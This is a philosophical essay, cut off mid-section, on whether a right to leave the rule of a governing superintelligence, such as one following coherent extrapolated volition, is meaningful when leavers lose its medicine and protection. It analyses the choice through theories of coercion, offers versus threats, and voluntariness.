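# Is a Right to Leave Meaningful When Leaving Means Giving Up Superintelligent Technology?

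## What would leaving mean, and what would it cost?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. No superintelligence governs anyone today, but since at least the early 2000s, people who worry about AI safety have asked what one should do if somebody could build it and choose its aims. In some of their answers, it would act on behalf of humanity as a whole, and its decisions would bind the people living under it whether or not they agreed, which would make it a governing AI.

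An obvious safeguard for people who object to the AI's rule is a right to leave, meaning a recognized freedom to end that rule over oneself, either by moving away or by refusing it where one lives. People who use this right are leavers, and the rest are stayers. But the AI might also be the only source of medicine that could add centuries to a life, of great material wealth, and of protection from dangers that nothing weaker could stop. If leavers lose all that, it is unclear whether stayers have agreed to the AI's rule or have merely found it impossible to refuse. Older debates in philosophy about coercion, voluntary choice and political consent bear on this problem, but applying them requires knowing what rule a person would be leaving, where she could go, and what she would give up.

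### An AI that acts on what people would want

The best-known answer of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, so anyone who hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him.

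CEV extends this beyond Fred and his boxes to every person and every question. The AI would model human minds well enough to estimate what people would think if they learned more, reflected for longer, and grew up further together. It would then look for wishes that these improved people share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer account on an AI wiki, illustrates the idea with paperclips and pizza. The AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object on reflection, but it would leave pizza toppings alone, because people would still disagree about them. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so Yudkowsky allows a strong, clear preference in 10 percent of humanity to offset a weak, muddled one in 60 percent.

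If the extrapolation goes only a short distance, a person would readily accept the result once somebody explained it. At medium distance she would accept it only after long education and argument, and at long distance her present self would find it incomprehensible.

The demand for an opt-out arises because an AI of this sort could act against a person's spoken refusal and claim, perhaps correctly, to be carrying out her will. Yudkowsky sees the danger when humans do this to one another. He writes that a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. But his reasons are human failings (we extrapolate badly, and we are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good), and he thinks different precautions apply to a machine. He may be right, but a person living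 under the machine would have no independent way to check whether it was carrying out her will, and she may reasonably want a way to refuse that does not depend on the AI's model of her.

### What CEV offers an objector

CEV does give objections special weight. Yudkowsky writes that the AI should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Blocking a possible future would take less agreement than steering humanity into a particular one. As the extrapolation runs further out and becomes less predictable, its authority to require things should fade faster than its authority to forbid them. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp, that would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the future depends on decisions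 humanity has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait.

All this offers less to someone who wants to leave than it may seem to. The "no" comes from extrapolated selves. The calculation gives some weight to a person's present refusal, but the horror her wiser self would predictably feel at that refusal can outweigh it. Yudkowsky also partly withdrew the rule in the same paper. He reclassified his rules about agreement and influence as features of a pleasant world to live in. He thought they might or might not belong in the AI's starting program, because a built-in need for compromise could block the move to better rules.

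The paper describes a way out for humanity collectively, but none for individuals. If humanity's extrapolated volition did not want the system, the system would replace itself with something else or shut down. Yudkowsky considered an AI that follows each person's own extrapolated wishes separately. He thought it might make sense as a final arrangement but rejected it as a first one, because a collective process can later decide to hand power to individuals, whereas a process built out of separate individuals cannot revise the rules by which they affect each other, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

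One of Yudkowsky's correspondents objected that CEV could coerce particular people. He wanted the minority who believe in inalienable rights to have power "not over me, but over themselves", which is close to asking for a right to leave. Yudkowsky replied that writing such a right into the AI would impose the programmers' libertarianism on all of humanity, though he conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting process that permits coercion. He guessed that whatever succeeded CEV would contain a bill of rights, but he would not write one himself because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also denied that CEV has any moral authority and felt no obligation to bring his own opinions into line with it. People who disagree with the AI can therefore keep their opinions, but its actions will still affect them.

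The argument from irreversibility seems stronger against individual wish-granting than against exit. Someone who leaves asks the AI only to stop, not to serve her extrapolated wishes or rearrange other people's lives around them. A guaranteed exit would still be a fixed rule that a programmer had to write and could easily write badly, but this is less of a worry because the rule covers less.

People might still check the result before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and decide only whether to proceed or stop. Arbital keeps that idea and adds an up-or-down vote on the result, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. Neither check gives anyone else a way to leave. Arbital's most hopeful passage for people who want to leave is about animals. It argues that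 if a small part of the population would strongly oppose cruelty to animals and nobody else gains much from it, the minority should prevail. By the same reasoning, people who deeply object to the AI's rule might win an exit if the majority loses little by releasing them and they would still object after extrapolation. But this is a prediction about what the AI would conclude, and a right is weak if it depends on what the ruler concludes about an improved version of you, so a right to leave has to be added to CEV.

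### Ways of leaving

People who ask to leave may mean different things. The most familiar is moving to separate territory, as an emigrant does. This requires somewhere to go, and the AI must stay out of that territory for as long as the leavers want.

An objector might instead ask to stay where she is but outside the AI's jurisdiction, so that she keeps her house and neighbours and the AI's decisions no longer bind her. This is fairly easy to picture if the AI rules through something like laws, since a law can exempt an address. It is much harder if the AI rules through the environment. Yudkowsky imagined that CEV might choose a few universal background rules that would work like laws of nature, and his example of such a rule in the present world is that people age, weaken and die. It is unclear what it would mean to stay on the same street and be exempt from a change to a rule like that.

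A person can also refuse particular services, such as the rejuvenation treatment or the AI's advice, and otherwise live as the stayers do. Strictly speaking, she has not left, because the AI still governs her. Considering this case separately helps distinguish objections to the AI's rule from objections to its technology, which are easily confused. Someone might want the AI's medicine without being governed by it, or accept its rule but not want anything injected into them.

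### What a leaver loses

The exit cost is everything a person loses by leaving, whoever or whatever causes the loss. Some of these losses are common in emigration, such as separation from friends and relatives who stay behind. The losses specific to giving up superintelligence are the medicine, abundance and protection it provides.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence could find cures for all diseases and therapies that return old people to youthful health. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease has destroyed. About 170,000 people now die every day. Someone who leaves and loses access to this medicine would live about as long as people do now.

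Abundance is harder to quantify. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth in the developing world, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. Amodei says he is less sure of this than of the medical gains. An economy growing at that rate is about six times as large after a decade. A community of leavers whose economy stood still for those ten years would be no poorer than before, but would live next to people about six times as rich as they used to be.

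A leaver without the medicine would be about as well off as people are now, but one without protection could be a good deal worse off. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence that shared human aims could help avert wars and counter new biological weapons. He also points out that AI systems just short of superintelligence might spread the means to make such weapons, or release swarms of autonomous drones. A leaver without protection may therefore face dangers that would not exist if nobody had developed the technology. This affects whether the AI's terms are an offer or a threat, because that depends on the baseline, the situation with which one compares the proposal. How much a leaver must lose also depends on which benefits the AI could supply to people who reject its rule.

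### Amodei on people who refuse

Very little writing about advanced AI directly discusses refusing it. One exception is a paragraph by Amodei on what he calls "the opt-out problem", in which people turn down benefits that AI makes possible. He compares them with the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. He fears a feedback loop in which those least able to make good decisions could refuse the technologies that improve decision-making, fall further behind, and end up as a "dystopian underclass". He does not think it ethical to coerce them, and proposes improving public understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI. He is reassured by history, because movements against technology are loud, but most people eventually adopt health and consumer technologies when the choice is an individual one. The technologies that do get held back, such as nuclear power, are usually matters of collective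 decision. He suspects that the problem will fade with time.

That forecast may well be right for the cases he describes, but they all involve refusing a service that comes with no political terms. People who resisted mobile phones and later bought one did not agree to be governed by the phone company. If most people would eventually take a longevity treatment, that is evidence that the treatment is attractive, but not that they accept an AI that makes its rule a condition of the treatment. If anything, it shows how much pressure such a condition could exert. The remedy of persuading refusers with an AI's help is fairly innocent when the subject is a vaccine, but less so when the subject is whether to keep living under that AI.

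### A worked price

Bostrom's paper provides figures for a rough estimate of the medical part of the exit cost. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With superintelligence, he supposes that the yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties and stays there. That risk is around 0.07 percent, so life expectancy would be its inverse, about 1,400 years.

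Let *m* be a constant yearly risk of death and *r* a discount rate, which expresses how much less a person cares about a year of life for each year further in the future it is. The chance of being alive after *t* years is e^(−*mt*), and the weight on that year is e^(−*rt*). Adding up their product over all future time gives an expected discounted life of 1/(*m* + *r*). With no discounting, this is 1,400 years for a stayer and 40 for a leaver, so staying is worth 35 times as much. At 3 percent, the rate that Bostrom treats as medium, it is 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6 years, for a stayer and 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, for a leaver, so staying is worth 1.8 times as much.

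The discount rate accounts for the entire gap between 35 and 1.8. The ratio is 2.5 at his low rate of 1.5 percent, and it falls to 1.5 at his high rate of 5 percent. Because the model counts the risk of dying separately, the rate reflects only how much less a person cares about the future, and many philosophers think a rational person would not discount the future this way. The same formula applies to other cases that matter for leaving.

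| Case | Expected years, no discounting | Expected years at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 1,400 | 32.6 |
| Leaving for good, at today's risk of death | 40 | 18.2 |
| Leaving for good, with that risk doubled | 20 | 12.5 |
| Leaving for good, with ten years left to live | 10 | 7.7 |
| Leaving for ten years, then returning | 1,099 | 26.5 |

The row with the doubled risk roughly represents the loss of protection. Some people give up much more than others when they use the same right to leave. At 3 percent, the person with ten years left gives up more than three quarters of her expected discounted life, while the average person gives up less than half. I think the last row would be misleading if it suggested safety, so the risk needs stating too.

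About 22 percent of those who leave for ten years would die before they could return. Even so, people lose far less by leaving if they can come back. At 3 percent, the option to return recovers more than half of the loss.

These figures are assumptions. Bostrom models when humanity should launch superintelligence, given some chance that the launch kills everyone, and says he is not recommending any particular policy. The calculation here instead assumes that the launch has already gone well, that leavers make no medical progress of their own, and that every year of life is equally valuable. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, which suggests that later years add less value. With his medium allowance for this, the ratio of 35 falls to about 14, and the ratio of 1.8 to about 1.5. Without that allowance, if life among the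 stayers were twice as good as life is now, the 1.8 would double to 3.6.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper counts only people alive today, that it measures their well-being and largely ignores their preferences, and that it contains "not a word about consent". He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Counting only living people matters little when the question is whether one adult should leave, though it would matter if she had children. The objection about preferences does apply, because someone who thinks that seventy years make a full life, a view Bostrom discusses and rejects, loses little of what she values by giving up the medicine, regardless of the figures in the table. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence,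 since requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Billions of people could still have said no, and an exit is the most obvious thing to offer them.

### What the right is for

Whether leaving means giving up too much depends on the purpose of the right to leave, and there are three it might serve. The most demanding is to make staying consensual. If people who stay count as having agreed because they could have left, then leaving must have been something they could reasonably be expected to do, and a loss of the size shown in the table puts that in doubt.

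A right to leave can also offer refuge. Some people may find life under the AI intolerable, for example on religious grounds or because they cannot bear to have a machine interpret their wishes. They need somewhere else to live decently, and they do not mind that nearly everyone else would think it absurd to give up so much.

A right to leave also puts pressure on the ruler. A government that loses people when it rules badly has a reason to rule better, at least if it needs them. A superintelligence may not need anyone's taxes or labour, but it or the people overseeing it could still learn from departures. If the AI has extrapolated human wishes wrongly, people leaving is evidence of the error that doesn't depend on the extrapolation. That evidence is weaker when leaving means giving up a lot, because most people who think the AI has misunderstood their wishes will stay for the medicine.

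## Is the choice to stay or leave an offer or a threat?

Suppose a governing AI gives every adult a choice between accepting its rule and living without its technology. Supporters will call this an offer, because nobody had the technology before and anyone can refuse. Critics will call it a threat, because people who refuse may die centuries before their neighbours. The two sides can agree about what happens to people who refuse and still disagree about the label, because supporters compare those people's lives with life before the technology, while critics compare them with the lives of people who accept.

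The label matters because most philosophers think that threats coerce people and ordinary offers do not. If the proposal is a threat, the fact that billions of people stayed is poor evidence that they welcomed the AI's rule. (Whether a person under pressure can still give valid consent is a separate question, and the answer may be yes.)

### Comparing refusal with a baseline

Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, describes and then criticizes the political philosopher Hillel Steiner's method for distinguishing offers from threats. The method compares how well a person does if she accepts a proposal (*a*), how well she does if she refuses (*b*), and how well she would have done if nobody had made the proposal (*n*, the baseline). An offer has *a* > *b* = *n*, since accepting makes her better off than the baseline and refusing leaves her at it. A threat has *n* > *a* > *b*. For example, a robbery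 victim would rather never have met the robber, but having met him, she would rather lose her purse than her life. If *a* > *n* > *b*, the proposal both rewards acceptance and penalizes refusal, a mixture Steiner called a throffer.

In the worked example above, undiscounted life expectancy is 1,400 years for a stayer and 40 for a leaver. Whether the choice is an offer or a threat depends largely on *n*. If the leaver would have had 40 years anyway, she has received an offer. If the arrival of advanced AI has doubled the risk of death outside, *b* falls to 20 while *n* stays at 40, and the proposal is a throffer. If the AI had been treating everyone unconditionally until last week, *n* is 1,400 years with no duty to obey, and anyone who would prefer those years without the duty has received a threat.

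Stevens objects that an offer can be unwelcome, with *b* ranked above *a*. This is true for some leavers. Someone who does not want a longer life and dislikes the idea of a machine ruling her may rank refusal first, but she has still received an offer. The comparison that matters for a right to leave is between *b* and *n*, because *b* is what the right gives her.

Asking whether a proposal attaches something bad to refusal isn't enough to tell a threat from an offer without a baseline. Anderson (2008) explains why in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, using the example of a man who owns a first edition of *On Liberty* and demands an exorbitant price from a collector who feels that his life is incomplete without it. Like a robber, the owner makes a demand and says what will happen if it isn't met. But a collector who refuses is no worse off than he was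 before the demand.

### What to expect, and what others owe

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces most of the modern discussion to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a task. The proposal is an offer when compared with the expected course of events, in which the slave is beaten, but a threat when compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats or owns him.

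Nozick lets the recipient's preference decide between the two baselines. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which nobody beats him, so he has received a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) describes another of Nozick's cases. A supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands one day that the addict also perform some disagreeable task. Morality may require the supplier to sell him nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new demand is a threat by Nozick's standard.

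For a governing AI, the expected course of events depends on when it sets its terms. On its first day in power, nobody has reason to expect free rejuvenation, so making the treatment conditional is an offer by this baseline. If it imposes the same condition after thirty years of free treatment, people are in the addict's position, because they have planned their lives around an unconditional supply. It would therefore be better for the AI to announce its terms at the start, though this would also be an easy way to make a harsh condition look like an offer.

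The moral baseline requires a view about what the AI owes people, and that view can determine whether a demand counts as coercion. *Coercion* (Garnett, 2018) compares two pharmacists. A private pharmacist asks $50, a reasonable price, for a medicine that the customer urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine free, demands a $50 kickback. Each customer pays $50 or goes without, but only the second could reasonably ask for his money back on the grounds of coercion, because he already had a right to the medicine.

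At first sight, an AI that a company builds and sells access to resembles the private pharmacist. An AI that follows CEV is harder to see that way, because its justification is that it acts for humanity, which includes the people who leave. Requiring obedience in exchange for its benefits therefore looks more like the kickback. A supporter could reply that serving humanity requires common rules, and that the AI owes its benefits only to people who keep them. That reply is somewhat convincing for a rule against making plagues, but much less so for a general duty to obey.

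According to Zimmerman, Harry Frankfurt objected that if the baseline is what a proposer usually does, every price rise counts as a threat, even when the customer can buy more cheaply next door. Frankfurt's own test was whether the seller takes improper advantage of a customer who is in his power. Zimmerman fixes the problem by asking what the person could do for herself if nobody made the proposal, including what she could get from other people.

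People who need the AI's medicine and can get it nowhere else are clearly in its power. On Frankfurt's view, whether the AI is threatening them then depends on whether its demand is improper. Zimmerman doubts that a threat requires an improper demand, and borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor tells a college that he will stop his yearly gifts unless it admits more women. He has no duty to give, and his cause may be just, but he is still threatening the college. By the same reasoning, a ruler could have excellent motives for demanding obedience and still be making a threat.

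### Offers that leave no reasonable choice

All this assumes that only threats coerce, but Joel Feinberg thought some offers do too. In his example, a millionaire will pay for the treatment a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. Her child was dying before she met him, so by the expected baseline he makes her an offer. Kiener explains that Feinberg considers it a coercive offer, because it improves on her situation but arranges her options so that she must comply or suffer something unacceptable. This holds even if the millionaire didn't cause her poverty and has no other control over her situation.

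Feinberg's test depends on how bad a person thinks the alternatives are, so the same proposal from the AI could coerce one adult and leave her neighbour free. A woman of eighty with a treatable cancer is in roughly the mother's position, but a healthy man of thirty who would be content with an ordinary lifespan is not. Feinberg also thought that the millionaire increases the mother's freedom, because she now has a way to save her child. Supporters of the AI can rightly say the same about the cancer patient, but it does not follow that she can reasonably refuse.

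Alan Wertheimer judged such cases by what the proposer owes the other person. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on his work, uses the example of a rescuer who will save a drowning man for $10,000. If the baseline is what will happen without the rescuer, the proposal is an offer, because the man would rather pay than drown. If the rescuer has a duty to save him, the baseline is a free rescue, and charging for it is a threat, because he would rather be saved for free.

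The cancer patient has a strong case on this view too, provided that the AI can cure her without much burden on anyone. A healthy person who wants another thousand years has a weaker case, because few accounts of the duty to rescue extend that far. The AI's demand also lasts longer than the rescuer's, since the swimmer pays once and goes home, whereas someone who accepts the AI's rule must live under it for as long as the treatment keeps her alive.

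Wertheimer thought the correct baseline could depend on the purpose. According to the handout, he and Feinberg agreed that the mother's consent might be voluntary enough to clear the millionaire of a sex crime but not to bind her to a contract. The same seems true of the AI. A patient's consent might be voluntary enough that giving her an injection isn't assault, but far too weak to commit her to centuries of obedience.

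Zimmerman has a more general objection to moral baselines. People argue about coercion because they think it is a reason to object to an arrangement. If they must settle everyone's rights before they can tell whether an arrangement is coercive, they will already know whether it is objectionable. Anyone who has shown that the AI owes leavers the medicine has shown that withholding it is wrong, and gains little by adding that the proposal is a threat. But the two pharmacists are difficult to tell apart without mentioning rights, so the objection doesn't rule out moral baselines altogether.

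### How the person came to need the offer

Zimmerman's alternative leaves rights out. He grants that the slave owner makes an offer, but argues that it is coercive because the slave would strongly prefer not to be a slave. People can always imagine something better, so he adds two conditions. The preferred situation must be feasible when the proposer makes the offer, and the proposer must be preventing the person from having it.

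Zimmerman illustrates the second condition with two factory owners on an island, where every job is much worse than the jobs on the mainland. The first owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach, and returns the next day to propose that he work in the factory or starve. The other owner had no part in the kidnapping, but he sees the man's plight, reaches him first, and proposes the same terms. Zimmerman thinks that both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper put him in a position where he had to accept.

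In another pair of cases, a man quietly buys up all the penicillin and charges an infected customer an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that he coerces the customer. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin, the owner of the last supply could charge the same price and would merely exploit the customer. A governing AI that is the only source of rejuvenation resembles the owner of the last supply if nobody else has managed to invent it, but resembles the man who bought up the penicillin if it shut down the other laboratories.

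The AI isn't cleared of coercion just because its makers did the shutting down. Zimmerman says that a slave owner's offer is coercive even if somebody else enslaved the slave, as long as the owner now prevents the slave from freeing himself. An AI that keeps its makers' obstacles in place is likewise preventing people from having whatever those obstacles block.

Lawrence Alexander argued that these conditions count too many offers as coercive. A short reference article, also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, summarizes his objection. Capitalists could hand all their capital to their workers, the workers would strongly prefer that, and the capitalists resist it, so almost every wage offer would be coercive. An AI could likewise give everything away, so attaching any condition to its offer would make the offer coercive. Zimmerman's paper partly answers this by distinguishing preventing someone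 from getting a thing from merely not giving it to her. An AI that keeps a formula secret is merely not giving it to leavers, but if they work it out themselves and the AI destroys their factory, the AI is preventing them from getting what they could have made.

Some cases fall between these. Zimmerman describes workers in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy their steel plant when its owner closed it, but nobody would lend them the money. He leaves open whether the lenders prevented the purchase or just failed to help. Leavers could easily end up in the same position if the AI's society owned nearly all the advanced chips and declined to sell them any.

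### Being subject to another's will

Garnett thinks that people who argue about coercion are often discussing two different things. One is a wrong, which he explains in terms of rights. The other is being subject to another person's will, which is a way for a life to go badly. In his organ-sale case, a man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000 to a buyer who did not make him poor. The buyer might not violate any rights, but the man still acts under the buyer's control.

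Garnett gives three conditions for this kind of subjection in the case of proposals. First, the person acts because she believes that nothing else will save her from something seriously bad. Second, someone has deliberately got her to act, by helping to make that belief true or by deceiving her. Third, his reasons for wanting her to act are not simply the reasons that move her, as when a robber wants cash and his victim hands it over to stay alive.

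The last condition is especially relevant to CEV, because an AI that follows CEV is supposed to want what people want. In Garnett's example, someone gives a painkiller to a woman in agony, only to relieve her pain. She takes it for the same reason, so the will she follows is not foreign to her. If the giver also wants to test a new drug and she does not share that aim, she is subject to his will with respect to the test. Similarly, if a woman stays with an AI in order to live longer, and the AI wants her to stay only for that reason, it might not subject her to a foreign will. But the AI must share her actual reasons. If it wants her to stay because a wiser version of her would value its rule, and she stays for the medicine, their wills differ about the rule.

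Garnett also holds that a better price does not reduce this kind of coercion. The man who sells his kidney would be just as coerced if the buyer paid a million dollars, though it would be less plausible to say he was exploited. Similarly, more generous terms from the AI would make staying better but no less forced. Competition would do more to reduce the coercion. A worker with two acceptable job offers need not submit to either employer, and the same would be true of a person who could choose between two superintelligences with acceptable terms.

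His prison example shows how a right to leave could become a means of control. A prisoner who has spent most of her life in jail is terrified of release, and the warden threatens to free her unless she informs on other prisoners. The threat works even though release would give her more options. After two centuries among the stayers, many people might fear removal in the same way, so a right to leave should come with protection against expulsion.

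### The four baselines together

The table applies the possible baselines to the proposal "accept the AI's rule or live without its technology".

| Baseline | An offer if | A threat or coercive offer if |
|---|---|---|
| Life before the AI | Leavers can live at least as well as people did before | Leavers live worse, because of new dangers or because the old economy has gone |
| The expected course of events | People outside never had the technology and had no reason to expect it | People already had it unconditionally, and the AI has now added its rule as a condition |
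| What others owe each person | Nobody owes leavers the technology or a safe place to live without it | Leavers have a claim to some of it, such as a cheap cure for a fatal disease |
| What people would have had if the AI or its makers had not prevented it | Leavers lack the technology only because they cannot make it | Leavers could make it, and the AI or its makers stop them |

Two facts help a lot in judging whether the choice is an offer or a threat, even if we have not settled what the AI owes people: whether the old way of life survives outside, and whether the AI forbids people who leave from building their own superintelligence.

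If the old way of life survives and leavers may build what they like, then an AI that states its terms at the start makes an offer by every baseline except perhaps the moral one. Leavers keep what people had before and can try to invent the rest. If the old way of life survives but there is a ban on what leavers may build, refusing leaves people no worse off than before, but on Zimmerman's view the proposal is still coercive if leavers could have invented the rest without the ban. If the old way of life is gone, refusing leaves people worse off than before, with or without a ban, and an AI or group of makers that destroyed it is in the same position as the kidnapper.

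The old life could disappear without anyone attacking it. Modern hospitals, power grids and drug factories need a large economy with many specialists. If only ten thousand people leave, they can't reproduce the life of 2026, however peacefully the AI treats them, because their neighbours decided to stay. Nozick would have found nothing coercive in that. In his later work, as Zimmerman quotes it, a worker who must take a job or starve chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. A leaver loses much the same things whether others attack the old life or just decide not to join her, and this is a reason to distinguish what she loses from what somebody has done to her.

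Zimmerman's remarks on the early factories are a useful comparison. In his view, the mill owner's wage offer was coercive as long as some village life remained and the capitalist class prevented people from returning to it. He suggests there may have been a later period when the villages could no longer support people better than the mills did and socialism was not yet possible. The offer was not coercive in that period, by that measure, because no better alternative outside capitalism was feasible.

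It seems better to apply Zimmerman's feasibility condition by asking what would have been feasible if the proposer had not interfered, even when nobody can now undo the interference. Otherwise, the condition might seem to clear the AI of coercion if it waited until the old economy was beyond repair. Zimmerman himself says that a man makes a coercive offer if he secretly removes the life jacket from a boat and later charges the drowning owner for a rescue.

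Feinberg and Garnett can judge whether the AI's proposal is coercive without choosing one of these baselines. A decent life outside still matters on their accounts because it makes refusal bearable, and a rival superintelligence matters because it would give people somewhere else to go.

### Why leavers would probably face a ban

A governing AI would have a strong reason to forbid rival AIs even if it cared about leavers. A border that keeps people apart would not contain a hostile superintelligence, so if leavers built one by mistake, it could kill everyone. An AI that cared only about its own power would also want a ban, because a rival might be the only thing that could remove it. People could therefore learn little from a ban about which kind of AI governed them.

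Figures from Bostrom's model show how far the two groups' interests diverge. Suppose leavers could immediately build a superintelligence that would either kill everyone or give them the stayers' life expectancy. Without discounting, they would gain expected years at any risk of death below 97 percent, because a small chance of 1,400 years is worth more than a certain 40. At a 3 percent discount rate, they would still gain at any risk below about 44 percent.

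Stayers already have the long lives, so they would bear the risk and gain nothing. Without discounting, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would reduce each stayer's life expectancy by 14 years, or 112 billion years across eight billion stayers. A million leavers would gain about 1.3 billion years in total. The model leaves out a great deal, including any value in self-government, but a ban would be hard to resist when the stayers' expected loss is roughly 80 times the leavers' gain.

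Enforcing the ban would also limit how fully anyone could leave, because the leavers would remain subject to at least one of the AI's rules. The AI might need to inspect their computers, count their chips, and restrict some of their research for as long as they live apart. The spread of nuclear weapons raises a similar problem, but a country that gives up superintelligence may lose the ability to invent new medicines as well as a weapon, while one that gives up the bomb can continue its medical research.

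Even an entirely justified ban meets Zimmerman's second condition, which requires only that the AI prevent people from reaching a situation they strongly prefer. Zimmerman defends this feature against an editor's example. A man steals a car and relies on it for years, until the owner takes it back and offers to give it back to him in exchange for disagreeable work. The owner was within his rights to take the car, so perhaps he does not coerce the thief. Zimmerman says he is unsure, and that a good theory may require people to give up a few intuitions.

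He also says that when a proposer is actively preventing an alternative, the harm it would do to the proposer does not make it infeasible. Freeing a slave is feasible even if it ruins the owner. So the danger to stayers, which is the best reason for the ban, does not make the alternative infeasible. The danger might mean that leavers would not strongly prefer the alternative, since they would die too, but the figures above suggest that many would accept a considerable risk.

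Supporters of the AI have a better reply, which draws on Zimmerman's doubts about the role of intention in coercion. He compares two prosecutors who charge a man with trafficking heroin and then offer him a bargain for a lighter charge. The first believes he can prove trafficking and thinks of the bargain only afterwards. The second has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the man into accepting. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor coerces the man, though he admits he does not know whether coercion always requires such an intention. An AI that bans rivals purely for safety resembles the first prosecutor.

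This reply seems weaker when applied to medicine. Safety is a reason to stop leavers from building a superintelligence, but not to deny them the treatments it would have invented. If the AI stops them from producing a cure and then demands obedience in exchange for it, the AI is using the ban as leverage, whatever the ban was originally for. Nozick himself thought that people who forbid others to take risks may owe them compensation. Whether the AI could supply the cure without ruling the leavers is a question about unbundling.

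The feasibility condition limits the argument. A ban takes from leavers only what they could have achieved in time to use it. If they would have needed thirty years to build a superintelligence, someone with ten years to live loses nothing by the ban. On Zimmerman's account, the AI's offer then does not coerce her, because the AI did not create her situation. Feinberg would probably say that the offer coerces her more than anyone, since she is the most desperate.

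Calling the ban coercive does not show that the AI should lift it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people think coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to function without some of it. Preventing human extinction is about as strong a justification as anyone could have. But the ban's defenders would then have to rely on the danger it averts, and couldn't also claim that the people who stayed had simply accepted a good offer.

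### Amodei's bargain with rival states

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes a bargain between states that resembles the AI's proposal to individuals. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, expand quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that support its strategy. He hopes the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing, so that they could receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. He compares the plan to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

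Amodei describes the plan as a carrot and a stick, and for many states it would be a throffer, an offer combined with a threat. A country that accepts gets medicine and growth that it would not otherwise have had, and one that refuses is more isolated and less secure than before. But a state that had a good chance of building powerful AI itself might prefer an open race to either accepting or refusing, in which case the plan is simply a threat. A small state with no AI industry loses little if it cannot buy advanced chips, so the plan is close to an offer if the coalition would never use force against it.

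The reference article on wage offers reports a view that the coerciveness of a throffer depends mainly on the strength of its threat, which suggests a way to test the bargain. If the coalition kept the sharing but dropped the restrictions on chips, some countries would presumably still join for the benefits alone. The more countries that joined only because of the restrictions, the more the bargain depended on its threat.

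The restrictions meet Zimmerman's prevention condition whenever a state could otherwise have built what it wanted. They also resemble his example of the bluffing prosecutor more than a pure safety ban does, because they are partly meant to make the coalition's terms hard to refuse. Amodei defends the restrictions by arguing that autocracies with powerful AI could dominate the world. If he is right, the restrictions may be justified, but that would not make a state's acceptance of the coalition's terms voluntary.

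The plan also gives governments the choice. If an autocrat refuses, his citizens go without the medicine, though most of them had no say and many would have accepted. The coalition could treat them anyway, but it would have less to offer their government in exchange for giving up the race.

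## Can a person freely choose to stay when leaving is unbearable?

Whether the AI's proposal is a threat depends partly on what the AI and its makers have done. But a person can lack any real alternative even if nobody has threatened her, so we also need to ask whether she stays voluntarily. She may not be staying voluntarily even if she is free to leave. A governing AI could keep its borders open and never punish anyone for leaving, and most people might still stay only because they could not survive anywhere else.

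### Two cities

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti uses two examples to separate freedom from voluntariness in her 2004 book *Liberty, Desert and the Market*. Colburn (2008) retells them in *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Daisy lives in Desert City and wants to leave. She is free to go because nobody would stop her, but she does not stay voluntarily, since she stays only because she knows she would die crossing the desert. Wendy lives in Wired City, behind a fence that nobody can get through. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is content there and has no wish to leave.

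A recognized right to leave would remove Wendy's fence but not help Daisy, who already has the right and cannot use it. People who depend on a governing AI to survive could easily be in Daisy's position.

On Olsaretti's definition, as Bornschein (2022) presents it in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes that all the alternatives are unacceptable. All other choices are voluntary. For Olsaretti, whether an alternative is unacceptable is an objective matter, but whether a person chose for that reason depends on her state of mind.

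### Staying for different reasons

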